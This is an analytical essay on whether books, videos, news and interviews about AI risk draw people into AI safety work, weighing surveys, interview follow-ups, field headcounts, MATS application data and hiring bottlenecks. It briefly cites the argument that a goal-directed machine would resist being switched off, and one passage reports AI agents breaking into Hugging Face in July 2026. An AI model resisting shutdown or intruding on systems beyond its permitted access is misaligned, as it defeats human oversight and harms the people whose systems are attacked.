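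The result is even less informative about recruitment than about campaigning. A campaign needs to move millions of people a little, but alignment research needs a few hundred people who care enough to retrain, and a message that leaves almost everyone unmoved could be the best way to find them. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to this point in a footnote, where they suggest that people already in AI safety are unusual in being able to think about their own death and still act. Extinction also did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, the age group most likely to be choosing a career, ranking fourth of the six themes.

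### What machine-learning researchers make of the texts

People who already have the technical skills could start alignment research soonest, but they seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested this with a randomised reading experiment inside a survey of 111 AI experts. Two-thirds were academic researchers, about a sixth worked in industry, and about a tenth were already in AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, so only about one in ten took part.

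Each person read one of four short excerpts:

- *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell summarises the worry that AI will pursue the wrong goals.
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that deals mainly with other technologies.
- *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of very rapid progress in the near future.
- A WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it does not mention extinction or human-level AI.

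Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but it did not clearly change more minds than the others. One text extrapolated from orders of magnitude, which one reader compared to Ray Kurzweil's habit of projecting computer power forward until it matches the brain.

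The experiment makes a large effect on experts unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text if they divided evenly. With groups that small, an effect like the quarter of a point that Hoes and Gilardi found in the public would usually go undetected. The excerpts also took less than five minutes to read, and some participants were safety researchers who needed no persuading.

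Field also found that many of the experts didn't know the basic ideas. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off. Experts who knew such terms tended to worry more. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always just switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

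Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, in which case teaching people the ideas would make them more concerned. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so concern could just as well lead to familiarity. The reading experiment doesn't help decide between these explanations, because five minutes with an excerpt is too little to make anyone familiar with the subject.

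In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed eight short texts and talks to 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences, and asked how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it. The favourite was the opening of *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the best received of Field's four texts, came fifth. The bottom three, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, were all pieces that people in EA tend to like.

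The researchers wanted to hear from other AI researchers and asked for empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on extinction or fear, so the books that recruited the present field are probably a poor way to recruit them. People who joined after reading Bostrom are the ones who didn't mind that kind of argument, and they may well recommend it to colleagues who dislike it.

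But researchers can like a text without changing their minds. Readers of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction, so there was little in them to disagree with. One guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on with the same career, while someone who had watched Gates's own talk, which came second, would at least know that alignment was a real field. Gates agreed that there was no data on what researchers think after reading different kinds of material. Another reader suspected that the writers' status explained much of the result, and suggested showing the same texts under different names, which would be cheap and well worth doing.

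One commenter also found it ethically alarming to choose arguments because they convince people, since this works equally well for false arguments. Others defended starting with uncontroversial points and letting researchers draw their own conclusions. Choosing arguments for their persuasiveness also poses a practical risk to alignment research, since people who joined because of a convenient argument may leave when they find its flaws.

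### Ninety-seven conversations

The best evidence on whether people act on the argument comes from Gates's earlier interviews with AI researchers. In February and March 2022, Gates talked to 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off, then discussed the researchers' responses with them.

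The invitation offered payment for an interview about how AI researchers see their field and did not mention AI safety, so the participants, unlike the Harvard audience, had not volunteered out of interest in that subject. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of those invited agreed, which favoured friendly, sociable people who had time or wanted the money. Such people may also be more willing than most to tell an interviewer that the conversation was useful.

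Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the 97 interviewees, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to take some new action at work. People who had said in the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect. Because nearly everyone contacted replied, there is little reason to worry that only enthusiasts did. The delay also helps, since answers given half a year later depend less on the mood of the conversation.

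Twelve of 82 researchers said the interview had led them to take a new action. This is encouraging, but Gates asked a yes-or-no question, so a researcher who had read one paper about alignment could truthfully give the same answer as one who had changed research topic. The researchers also judged for themselves whether the interview had caused the action. Some might have acted anyway, and a comparison group of similar researchers whom Gates had not interviewed would have shown how common such actions were without an interview.

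People's stated interest was a poor guide to what they later did. Of the 55 who gave some answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, usually on condition that they could learn more or find a specific problem to work on. None of the 13 was among the 12 who later reported a new action. This could be a coincidence. Eleven of the interested researchers answered the follow-up, and if each had the average 15% chance of acting, there would be about a one-in-six chance that none did. Even so, the result is a reason not to count people who express interest at the end of a conversation as new researchers.

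Gates's explanation is that researchers took the question of whether they would work on alignment more practically than intended. They considered whether they were free to take on a new project and whether anything in alignment was close to what they already did. If that is right, someone could find the argument convincing and still say no, or reject it and later take up a related problem that suited them. Gates concluded that anyone who wants researchers to add an alignment project should offer them concrete problems close to their current work, not just a general argument.

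It is hard for a popular book to offer problems suited to each reader's field, because it has to address people in every occupation. A specialist in computer vision, for example, needs a different list of problems from a specialist in statistics. In an hour's conversation, an interviewer can ask what the other person works on and respond to that.

It is hard to say which researchers are most open to the argument. Those who found both of Gates's arguments valid tended to work at higher-ranked universities and to have been cited more, which is encouraging if the aim is to recruit strong researchers. But Gates compared many variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so these patterns may be due to chance. Neither a researcher's sympathy for the arguments nor their expectations about when advanced AI would arrive predicted whether the interview had a lasting effect. There was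 weak evidence of a larger effect on people who were new to the subject, which would match the pattern at Harvard.

### How many people did anything

Only two of the six studies measured any action.

| Study | Participants | Belief | Intention | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | 89 at a lecture | 33% raised their estimate of the risk | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 members of the public | AI seemed more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five | Support for a petition; no share in the article | Signing a petition; no share in the article |
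| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 members of the public | Not measured | Ranking of messages only | Not measured |
| Field | 111 AI experts, 87 after the reading | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gates and Burns | 28 machine-learning researchers | Agreement with each text, but no change measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gates's interviews | 97 AI researchers, 82 followed up | 51% reported a lasting effect | 13 of 55 potentially interested in alignment research | 15% reported some new action at work |

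The 15% comes from hour-long personal interviews, so it is probably far too high an estimate for a book or an article. Many people never finish a book they buy, and an author can't answer readers' objections as they arise. The interviews also took place in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and may have been the first time some of these researchers took the idea of very capable AI seriously.

No one counted the people who changed career, either. If just one of Gates's twelve moved permanently into alignment research because of the interview, that would be one new researcher for less than 100 hours of conversation, plus the payments and the work of finding participants. In a field of about a thousand people, that would be worth the effort. But the number could also be zero. One more question in the follow-up email, asking what the new action was, would have largely settled this.

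The studies also included few of the people whose plans are easiest to change. Many of Open Philanthropy's respondents first came across these ideas by age 20, before most people settle on a career. Field and Gates studied people who had already trained in AI, and only four of the 89 people in the Harvard sample were undergraduates. An established researcher who becomes convinced has to give up a research programme, while a second-year student may only have to choose a different course. The argument's effect on students' careers could therefore be much larger than any effect in the table, but none of these studies followed students long enough to measure it.

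## News coverage, online video and the number of applicants

Experiments on readers and listeners rarely last long enough to show anyone changing jobs. A cruder method is to look at the whole field over several years and see whether more people apply to training programmes and find work after AI risk has been in the news. Two surges of attention are large enough for this comparison. One began with ChatGPT in November 2022 and lasted until mid-2023. The other began with *AI 2027* in April 2025 and was continuing in autumn 2026. The AI safety field grew quickly over these years, but technical research had begun to speed up before ChatGPT, and the main counts are too early to reflect the events of summer 2026.

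### How fast the field has grown

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists every safety organisation McAleese could find and estimates each one's full-time-equivalent staff. His earlier estimate for 2022 was about 400 people, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025 his estimate was 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. These estimates imply growth of about 40% a year for the whole field and 26% for technical research.

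A few other figures extend the series. 80,000 Hours says only a few dozen people worked full time on the problem in 2017, and its *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives funding amounts. MATS's *Summer 2022* and *Summer 2026* give the sizes of the fellowship's first full-scale cohort and its largest. The number of applicants comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data that does not appear on MATS's website and so deserves a little less trust.

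| Year | People working on AI safety | MATS | Philanthropic funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A few dozen | Did not exist | About $9 million |
| 2018–2021 | Missing | Began in 2021 | Missing |
| 2022 | About 400 | 31 fellows in summer | Missing |
| 2023 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2024 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2025 | About 1,100 | Missing | Over $400 million from Coefficient Giving alone |
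| 2026 | Missing | About 2,200 applicants and 120 fellows in summer | Over $1 billion planned by Coefficient Giving |

The missing yearly totals of applicants, from 2022 to 2024, are the most interesting because they would show whether the numbers jumped after ChatGPT or simply kept rising. MATS could probably supply some of them, since the selection analysis uses application data from five successive cohorts.

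*AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications from would-be MATS fellows were rising 1.8-fold a year, while "deployed research talent" was rising only 1.25-fold. After three years at those rates, there would be nearly six times as many applications but only about twice as many researchers. The effect of publicity would therefore look much larger if measured by applications than by researchers. The number of applications also depends on how a programme runs its admissions. Rejected applicants often apply again, and MATS first reviewed applications centrally in summer 2026, having previously left each research group to review its own.

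Readers of McAleese's post pointed out that he had counted the staff of safety organisations rather than the people working on safety. One, a technical safety researcher at a university, said that a lot of the work happens in places that don't call themselves safety organisations. Another, who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there were working on risks from very advanced AI. McAleese's list has 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, whereas Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI a few months later. His list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The total could easily be wrong by several hundred, though the growth rate will be about right if the two counts it is based on missed the same share of people.

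The number of people in the field has grown roughly in line with funding. Between 2017 and 2025 it rose about 30-fold, while funding rose at least 44-fold. This is unsurprising since, according to 80,000 Hours, grants pay for most of the organisations on its job board.

### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind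 and Anthropic.

If this brought people into the field, some of them should have started new organisations. The founding dates in McAleese's lists provide a rough check. These totals count Apart Research once, and a few organisations appear in both columns because they do both kinds of work.

| Year founded | Technical research | Policy, advocacy and other work |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
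| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |

The number of technical groups was already growing in 2021 and 2022, when few people outside the field were thinking about chatbots. Fewer started in 2023, but the number of new groups recovered in 2024. Policy and advocacy organisations did become more common after ChatGPT's release. Those that started in 2023 include the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI and the British and American governments' safety institutes. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, although some of them may already have been doing similar work under another name.

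This suggests that the publicity of 2023 reached campaigners and governments sooner than it reached technical researchers. But governments also hire researchers. About 240 of the 620 technical staff on the 2025 list worked at organisations that started in 2023 or later. The largest of these was the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff. If public alarm persuaded ministers to create the institute, those 50 jobs are partly an effect of the publicity.

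The dates are only rough evidence, however. Starting a research group takes time, so the news coverage of 2023 may have contributed to some of the groups founded in 2024. Organisations that opened and soon closed are easy to miss. The lists also give only one headcount for each organisation, so they can't show when the older ones grew.

A curve McAleese fitted in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, predicted 484 technical staff in 2025. He found 620, or 28% more. The difference of 136 is an upper limit on how many people publicity added only if the old trend would otherwise have continued and both counts were equally thorough. The second condition is doubtful, because in 2025 he used the AI tool Gemini Deep Research to look for organisations and asked readers to suggest others. Correcting the double entry for Apart would also reduce the difference by 10 to 40.

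Other events in the same months could also have affected the number of applicants. GPT-4 itself could worry a student who had read nothing about AI risk. There were also new places to apply to. MATS ran its first full-scale programme in the summer of 2022. BlueDot Impact started that August and has had more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022, according to its *Who we are*. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had supported work on AI safety, collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. The collapse took money from the field just as attention began to rise, so publicity could have had a larger effect than the figures show.

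Young people were becoming more interested in computing generally. IBTimes UK's *Record number of students apply for computing courses amid rise of AI* reports that applications to computing courses from British 18-year-olds rose almost 10%, from 86,630 in 2022 to 94,870 in 2023. The article links the rise to progress in AI, but most British school leavers apply by January, and in January 2023 ChatGPT had been out for less than two months. Growing interest in computing could explain some of the growth in applications to safety programmes, as well as the growth in applications to study software engineering.

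80,000 Hours attributes part of the field's growth to excitement about language models but thinks the field would have grown much less without organised field-building. It has an interest in this conclusion, because it does field-building itself and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of the other field-building. The field gained about 700 people between 2022 and 2025, but publicity, the models, the training programmes and the funding all grew over the same period, so the totals can't show how many of those people joined because of publicity.

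Better data would help, but the events also caused one another. GPT-4 prompted the pause letter, and newspapers covered the letter partly because their readers had been using ChatGPT. Even with perfectly matched monthly data on press coverage and applications, it would be hard to tell whether a student had been frightened by an article or by the product itself.

### From AI 2027 to the attack on Hugging Face

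*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book followed in September. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and resignations and open letters by laboratory staff kept AI risk in the news. The publicity may have encouraged some of the 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, but the number of applicants alone does not establish that it did.

The dates rule out part of that explanation. The summer programme began in June, so everyone on it had applied before the attack in July. Applications for the next cohort closed on 7 June (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, 2026), so the attack didn't prompt those either. McAleese made his second count in the month the book came out, so the book can hardly have added anyone to it. Any effect of the 2026 events on MATS applications could appear only in later cohorts.

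People may not act on AI risk until years after they first hear about it. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, people had typically come to its advisers' attention two to four years after first hearing of the ideas. If newcomers still take that long, those who became worried in the spring of 2023 would be establishing themselves between 2025 and 2027, in the middle of the later surge. Some of the 2026 applicants may therefore have been influenced more by Hinton than by *AI 2027*, and matching each year's headlines with the same year's applications would attribute some applications to the wrong headlines.

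The delay could be shorter now. A student who came across the argument in 2015 had few programmes to apply to, but by 2025 a student could find an application form the same evening. Any such change would again be due to the programmes as well as the publicity.

Applying also became more attractive. MATS had seven mentors in the summer of 2022 and 100 in the summer of 2026, including people from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood. For autumn 2026 it offered $5,000 a month, housing, meals and travel, plus another $8,000 a month for computing. It was moving to three programmes a year and adding tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to start organisations. Coefficient Giving planned to spend more than twice as much on AI safety in 2026 as in 2025. But AI companies were paying some employees millions of dollars, which must have drawn some capable people away from applying.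 A programme with more mentors, more subjects and good pay should attract more applicants even in a year without news about AI.

More applicants do not necessarily mean better researchers. According to the selection analysis, mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts before summer 2026. The ratings might have risen if publicity had brought in many outstanding people who would not otherwise have applied, but mentors probably compare fellows with one another, which would keep the average the same even if everyone improved. Applications also predict performance poorly. The information in them accounted for only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, so having more applications only somewhat improves selectors' chances of finding the best people.

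### Support among AI researchers

Support for safety research had grown among AI researchers before either surge. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues found that 47% of the researchers they surveyed wanted society to give it higher priority. The figure was 68% in autumn 2019, when Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, including some who had answered the earlier survey (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

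A rise of 21 points in three years is large, and neither ChatGPT nor the letters of 2023 can explain it. *Superintelligence*, the first research grants from Musk's money and the spread of safety workshops at conferences may all have contributed, but much more ordinary concerns may have too. Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly, so a respondent could want more safety research because of car crashes and have no interest in superintelligence. The five issues that respondents considered most important for the next ten years were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving vehicles, failures of critical systems, privacy, and mass surveillance. Respondents also gave less importance than the American public did to making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values.

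Only 524 of the 3,030 researchers invited in 2019 took part. If half of those who didn't respond wanted safety prioritised more, the true figure would be about 53% rather than 68%. The comparison with 2016 is less affected by non-response, provided that the same sort of people answered both times.

Newer surveys show that researchers can support safety work without accepting the case made in popular books. A critic commenting on 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two videos* (2025) cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought present approaches were unlikely to lead to AI with general, human-like abilities. The critic also cites a large survey from late 2023, in which researchers' median dates for such AI were 20 to 90 years later than in *AI 2027*. Someone who expects several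 more decades of research can favour more spending on safety yet see no reason to change fields this year.

Support for AI safety did not lead large numbers of people into the field, and most supporters presumably thought someone else should do the work. Three years after two-thirds of respondents had asked for more emphasis on safety, McAleese could find only about 300 people doing technical safety work.

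### The price of a minute of video

Online video is easier to study than news coverage because YouTube reports how long people watch and the makers usually know what they spent. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) uses this information to compare channels. GiveWell estimates how much good different health charities do per dollar, and Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wanted a similar unit for communication about AI. They chose the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

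Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. The three quality factors then adjust it:

- Qa is the value of the audience. A person chosen at random from the whole world scores 1, and most audiences should score between 1 and 10. Influence, money, intelligence and being at a turning point in a career all raise the score.
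- Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles. If five minutes of a video are worth one minute of Miles, it scores 0.2.
- Qm is how far the message agrees with what the person doing the calculation wants viewers to hear, from −1 to 1. Someone who most wants viewers to change careers might give 1 to a video that urges this, 0.5 to one that calls for a pause in AI development, and −1 to one that calls for faster development.

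Dividing the result by the cost gives minutes per dollar. The cost includes unpaid work, valued at the maker's normal rate, because otherwise a channel whose owner takes no salary would look cheaper than it is.

Abramovitch and Chen estimated that people had watched Miles's own channel for 31.6 million minutes, assuming that they saw a third of each video on average. They put the cost at $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million. The audience scored 12, and the message scored 1 for quality because Miles is the standard of comparison. If Qm is also 1, the result is 31.6 million × 12 ÷ $1 million, or about 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

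They found that good channels generally produced 150 to 300 minutes of viewing per dollar. Paying people the average global income to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24 after adjusting for its American audience. Neither of these last two figures includes the cost of making something to show. By this measure, a good channel is a cheap way to get people to spend time on the subject.

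Miles replied that he thought he had received only about $300,000 in total, though he got that figure from an AI search tool and admitted that he had not kept track of his grants. YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes watched on his channel, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his many appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer-science channel. His figures give about 5,700 minutes per dollar, 15 times the original estimate of 380. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the value of unpaid time, and using that cost lowers the result to about 1,700. Nobody has added Computerphile's own costs, which would lower it further. These differences arise without any change to the quality factors, which could also be disputed.

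Those factors are easy to dispute. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and says everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. These answers persuaded Abramovitch to rate Miles's audience much higher than the others. But he met most of the 50 at a venue and a regular social event in San Francisco, where people in AI safety are easy to find. Michael Trazzi, who makes videos and podcasts on the subject, objected that Miles had simply started first. The audience score is therefore based partly on a small, informal count of recruits that is subject to survivorship bias, and the formula multiplies that score by millions of minutes.

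Trazzi disputed his own score too. Abramovitch and Chen scored his short TikTok clips at 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, but he calculated 389 after correcting the viewing time and the cost. Abramovitch insisted that the cost include the weeks of unpaid work. Trazzi accepted the higher cost because his main complaint was about the viewing time.

Another commenter questioned whether minutes were the right measure. They would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour-long one, because they thought the first minute matters most to someone who has never heard the argument. When a different reader ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217 and Miles was near the bottom with seven. Advertisers seem to agree more with Abramovitch. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, said that advertisers pay 10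 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a longer video. Changing career may take even more persuasion than buying a product.

### From viewers to applicants

80,000 Hours made a video about *AI 2027* for its channel AI in Context. According to the retrospective, the video cost about $160,000, including staff time. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, at a cost of 11 cents per hour watched. The team had expected its first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. A second video, about the episode in which Musk's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, cost slightly more and had 2.7 million views.

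The team acknowledges that this is weak evidence of the videos' effect. It estimates that an hour of viewing is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. It had no good data on who was watching or whether they behaved differently afterwards, and it wanted viewers to do something but was not sure what. When a reader asked what the videos were meant to achieve, a team member called this the team's biggest open question.

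The *AI 2027* video was watched for about 525 minutes per dollar spent. If it eventually brought 100 people into alignment research who would otherwise have stayed out, it would have cost $1,600 per person, making it one of the best bargains in the field. But donors cannot tell from the viewing figure whether the video brought in 100 people or nobody.

The same problem affects newspapers. In the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's post, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in the press, reported 254 minutes of reading per dollar, not adjusted for quality. The organisation also surveyed people who had seen its work. On average, 22% came to regard AI as a threat to human survival and still did when asked again. From this, the founder estimated that the organisation had changed the minds of 1.8 million people. He admitted that the audience figures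 may be too high, since they are based mostly on newspaper circulation. Even if only one in 10,000 of those people had entered the field, that would be 180 people, about a sixth of everyone McAleese counted, but it is much more likely that almost none of them changed careers.

*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewer minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is for people to take action. One of Trazzi's examples suggests counting the actions viewers take instead. A video on the channel Siliconversations asked viewers to email their political representatives, and about 80,000 views led to about 2,000 emails, or one for every 40. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and Rational Animations, a much larger channel, produced fewer emails. Trazzi thinks this is because the Siliconversations video was entirely about sending the email, while other videos tend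 to discuss AI risk in general, with a link underneath.

A video that asked viewers to apply for a fellowship would get far fewer responses than one that asked them to send an email, because an email takes a few minutes and retraining takes years. But the responses would be a useful measure of recruitment. A programme could give each video its own link and count how many viewers started an application, finished it and won a place. The count would miss viewers who applied a year later by another route, and they may be the majority of viewers who apply.

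Programmes can also ask applicants where they first met the argument and how they heard of the programme. For recruitment, this would be more useful than the tick boxes MATS already uses to ask about previous involvement in AI safety. Those answers probably don't help much in choosing fellows either, according to the selection analysis, which suggests asking about depth of involvement instead. Trazzi says that several people from MATS and similar programmes have told him they discovered AI safety through his podcast, but he hears only from people who happen to talk to him. Asking all 2,200 applicants would include those who found the subject through a lecturer, a news report or a friend, and those whom MATS turned down. If 5% named a particular video, that would be 110 people, although some of them would have come across the argument elsewhere before the next deadline even without the video.

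## Where the people drawn in end up

Someone who decides to act on the argument about AI risk may get a job in AI safety, look for one without success, go into capabilities work (making AI more powerful), or drop the subject. A book about AI risk may increase that risk if it leads readers into capabilities work.

### Getting a job in AI safety

The best records cover people who completed a training fellowship, a small and unusually successful group among those the argument persuaded. MATS says 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. A tally of 647 alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, also came to about 80%, but the person who compiled it worked quickly, used AI tools, and had no formal definition of safety work.

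Those fellows looked for work when fewer people were finishing fellowships. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Ryan Kidd, gives a total of 446 MATS alumni. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone. If the field keeps growing at 40% a year, McAleese's count of 1,100 people implies about 440 new jobs a year. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kidd estimates that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, but even 4,000 would mean only 1,600 new jobs at that rate. Staff who leave also create some vacancies, and not every fellow needs a job straight away, since many go back to a degree and about one in nine of the 647 alumni did another fellowship. Even so, the 80% figure is probably too optimistic for people finishing in 2026.

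Newcomers need supervision, so money alone cannot quickly create enough jobs. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior researchers, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations therefore look for people who can work almost independently from the start. To identify such people, organisations rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. Some larger organisations had room for more people but could not get approval to hire them.

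The interviews give the impressions of people who do the hiring, few of them from policy organisations. MATS also has an interest in the finding, since its fellowship supplies the experience and recommendations that employers say they want. But the account fits the low acceptance rates and explains how a field can be short of people while turning away most applicants.

Suppose an organisation has four senior researchers who can each supervise three newcomers, so it can take 12 people. If a popular video doubles the number of applicants from 200 to 400, the organisation still hires 12 and rejects 200 more people.

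Doubling the pool from 200 to 400 applicants improves the 12 people hired, but by less than one might expect. If ability follows a bell curve and the organisation can identify the best applicants perfectly, the average hire is about 1.99 standard deviations above the average applicant with a pool of 200 and 2.27 with a pool of 400, a gain of 0.28. Selection is far from perfect, however. At MATS, the link between applications and mentors' later ratings is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28 to 0.58, which reduces the gain to between 0.08 and 0.16 of a standard deviation. The calculation also assumes that the people the video brought in are as able as the earlier applicants. If one of them is exceptional, the benefit could be much larger, but the organisation still has to notice that person among 400 applications.

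Newcomers can also create jobs. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that organisations were rejecting too much talent and that the field needed more employers, but conceded that joining an existing organisation and learning from its staff would normally be wiser. According to MATS, three of its alumni had started teams or organisations, including Apollo, by 2023. MATS now says that a tenth of its earlier alumni have done so. If ten of every hundred fellows start organisations and each hires nine people, they create enough jobs for all hundred. Whether a new non-profit will hire nine people is a guess, though, and many close before they reach that size.

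More money is also coming. One reader of Bergal's article expected donations from Anthropic's employees to make funding plentiful enough that good people and projects would be scarcer. Some of the new money pays for training rather than permanent jobs. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers that lasts just under five months, from September 2026 to February 2027. Its fellows will gain experience and contacts, and many will then join the others looking for work.

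Today's extra juniors could become the mentors the field lacks, but AI may leave them less time to do so. Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding agents than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. A commenter on Bergal's article guessed that perhaps half of the people who start serious AI safety work in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Bergal thought timing mattered mainly for programmes aimed at school pupils, because she had often seen university students and others do useful work within a year of getting involved.

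The AI safety field also needs people who do no research. MATS found growing demand for what it calls "Amplifiers", who manage projects, help researchers work together and turn technical findings into action. For policy jobs, the main gap was government experience, because candidates with strong technical skills often did not know how agencies and legislatures work. Operations staff, especially senior ones, are also hard to find, and only an estimated 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. A newspaper article that persuades an experienced civil servant may therefore help the field more than one that persuades another computer science student, even though it adds nobody to alignment research.

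### Looking for a job without finding one

Experienced people have trouble getting in too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who were trying to move into the field and seven people who ran organisations or worked on recruitment. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs, and one went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

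One organisation received 670 applications for one job running special projects. Some hiring managers were impressed by their applicants, and one regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage. Others complained that applicants had used AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the job that they could not discuss the experience they claimed. One organisation found that people with excellent CVs did surprisingly badly when it gave them real work to try.

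The interviewers also estimated how much time goes into unsuccessful applications. If 500 people each spend four hours applying, 1,996 of the 2,000 hours go to applications that fail. If only a tenth of the applications involve real effort, the unsuccessful ones still take about 200 hours, or five working weeks. When a campaign attracts more applicants without adding jobs, more time goes to unsuccessful applications, and some of the applicants could have spent that time on useful work.

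Seven of the 18 interviewees said they had reached a point where they could not keep going. Five had started building something of their own, such as a consultancy or a paid service, and three more were considering it. These numbers are weak evidence of how often people give up, because the interviewers found most participants through an earlier article about recruitment problems, which would have appealed to people having problems. The interviewers also did not separate those who had already made the move from those still trying.

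Rejection is harder to recover from in AI safety than in most professions. Kidd points out that someone rejected by Harvard or Google can try a less selective university or company, whereas AI safety may be too small to have a second tier. He thinks the best choice for many rejected applicants is a doctorate in computer science or an ordinary technology job, which he admits can be deeply unsatisfying for people who think very powerful AI is close. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)* attributes the problem to the job market rather than the candidates when skilled people who want to work cannot find a role.

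Both of Kidd's alternatives could benefit alignment research later. A rejected applicant might return after a doctorate, and MATS counts alumni in academia or industry as successes if they do more work relevant to alignment or gain skills for a later safety job. But a technology job can also lead to a career in capabilities work, especially for someone whom safety organisations have rejected several times. Nobody has followed a large group of rejected applicants to find out which outcome is more common.

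It is unclear how much a fellowship adds, even for those who succeed. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 respondents said the fellowship had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 cited professional connections and 21 cited a reference from their mentor. Better skills increase what the field can do. A stronger CV can help an employer choose the right candidate, but it may only help one good candidate get a job that another would have got.

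### The founding of the AI companies

The most serious charge against communication about AI risk is that it helped create the companies now racing to build powerful AI. Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all expressed concern about AI risk, and some have linked that concern to their decision to start a company.

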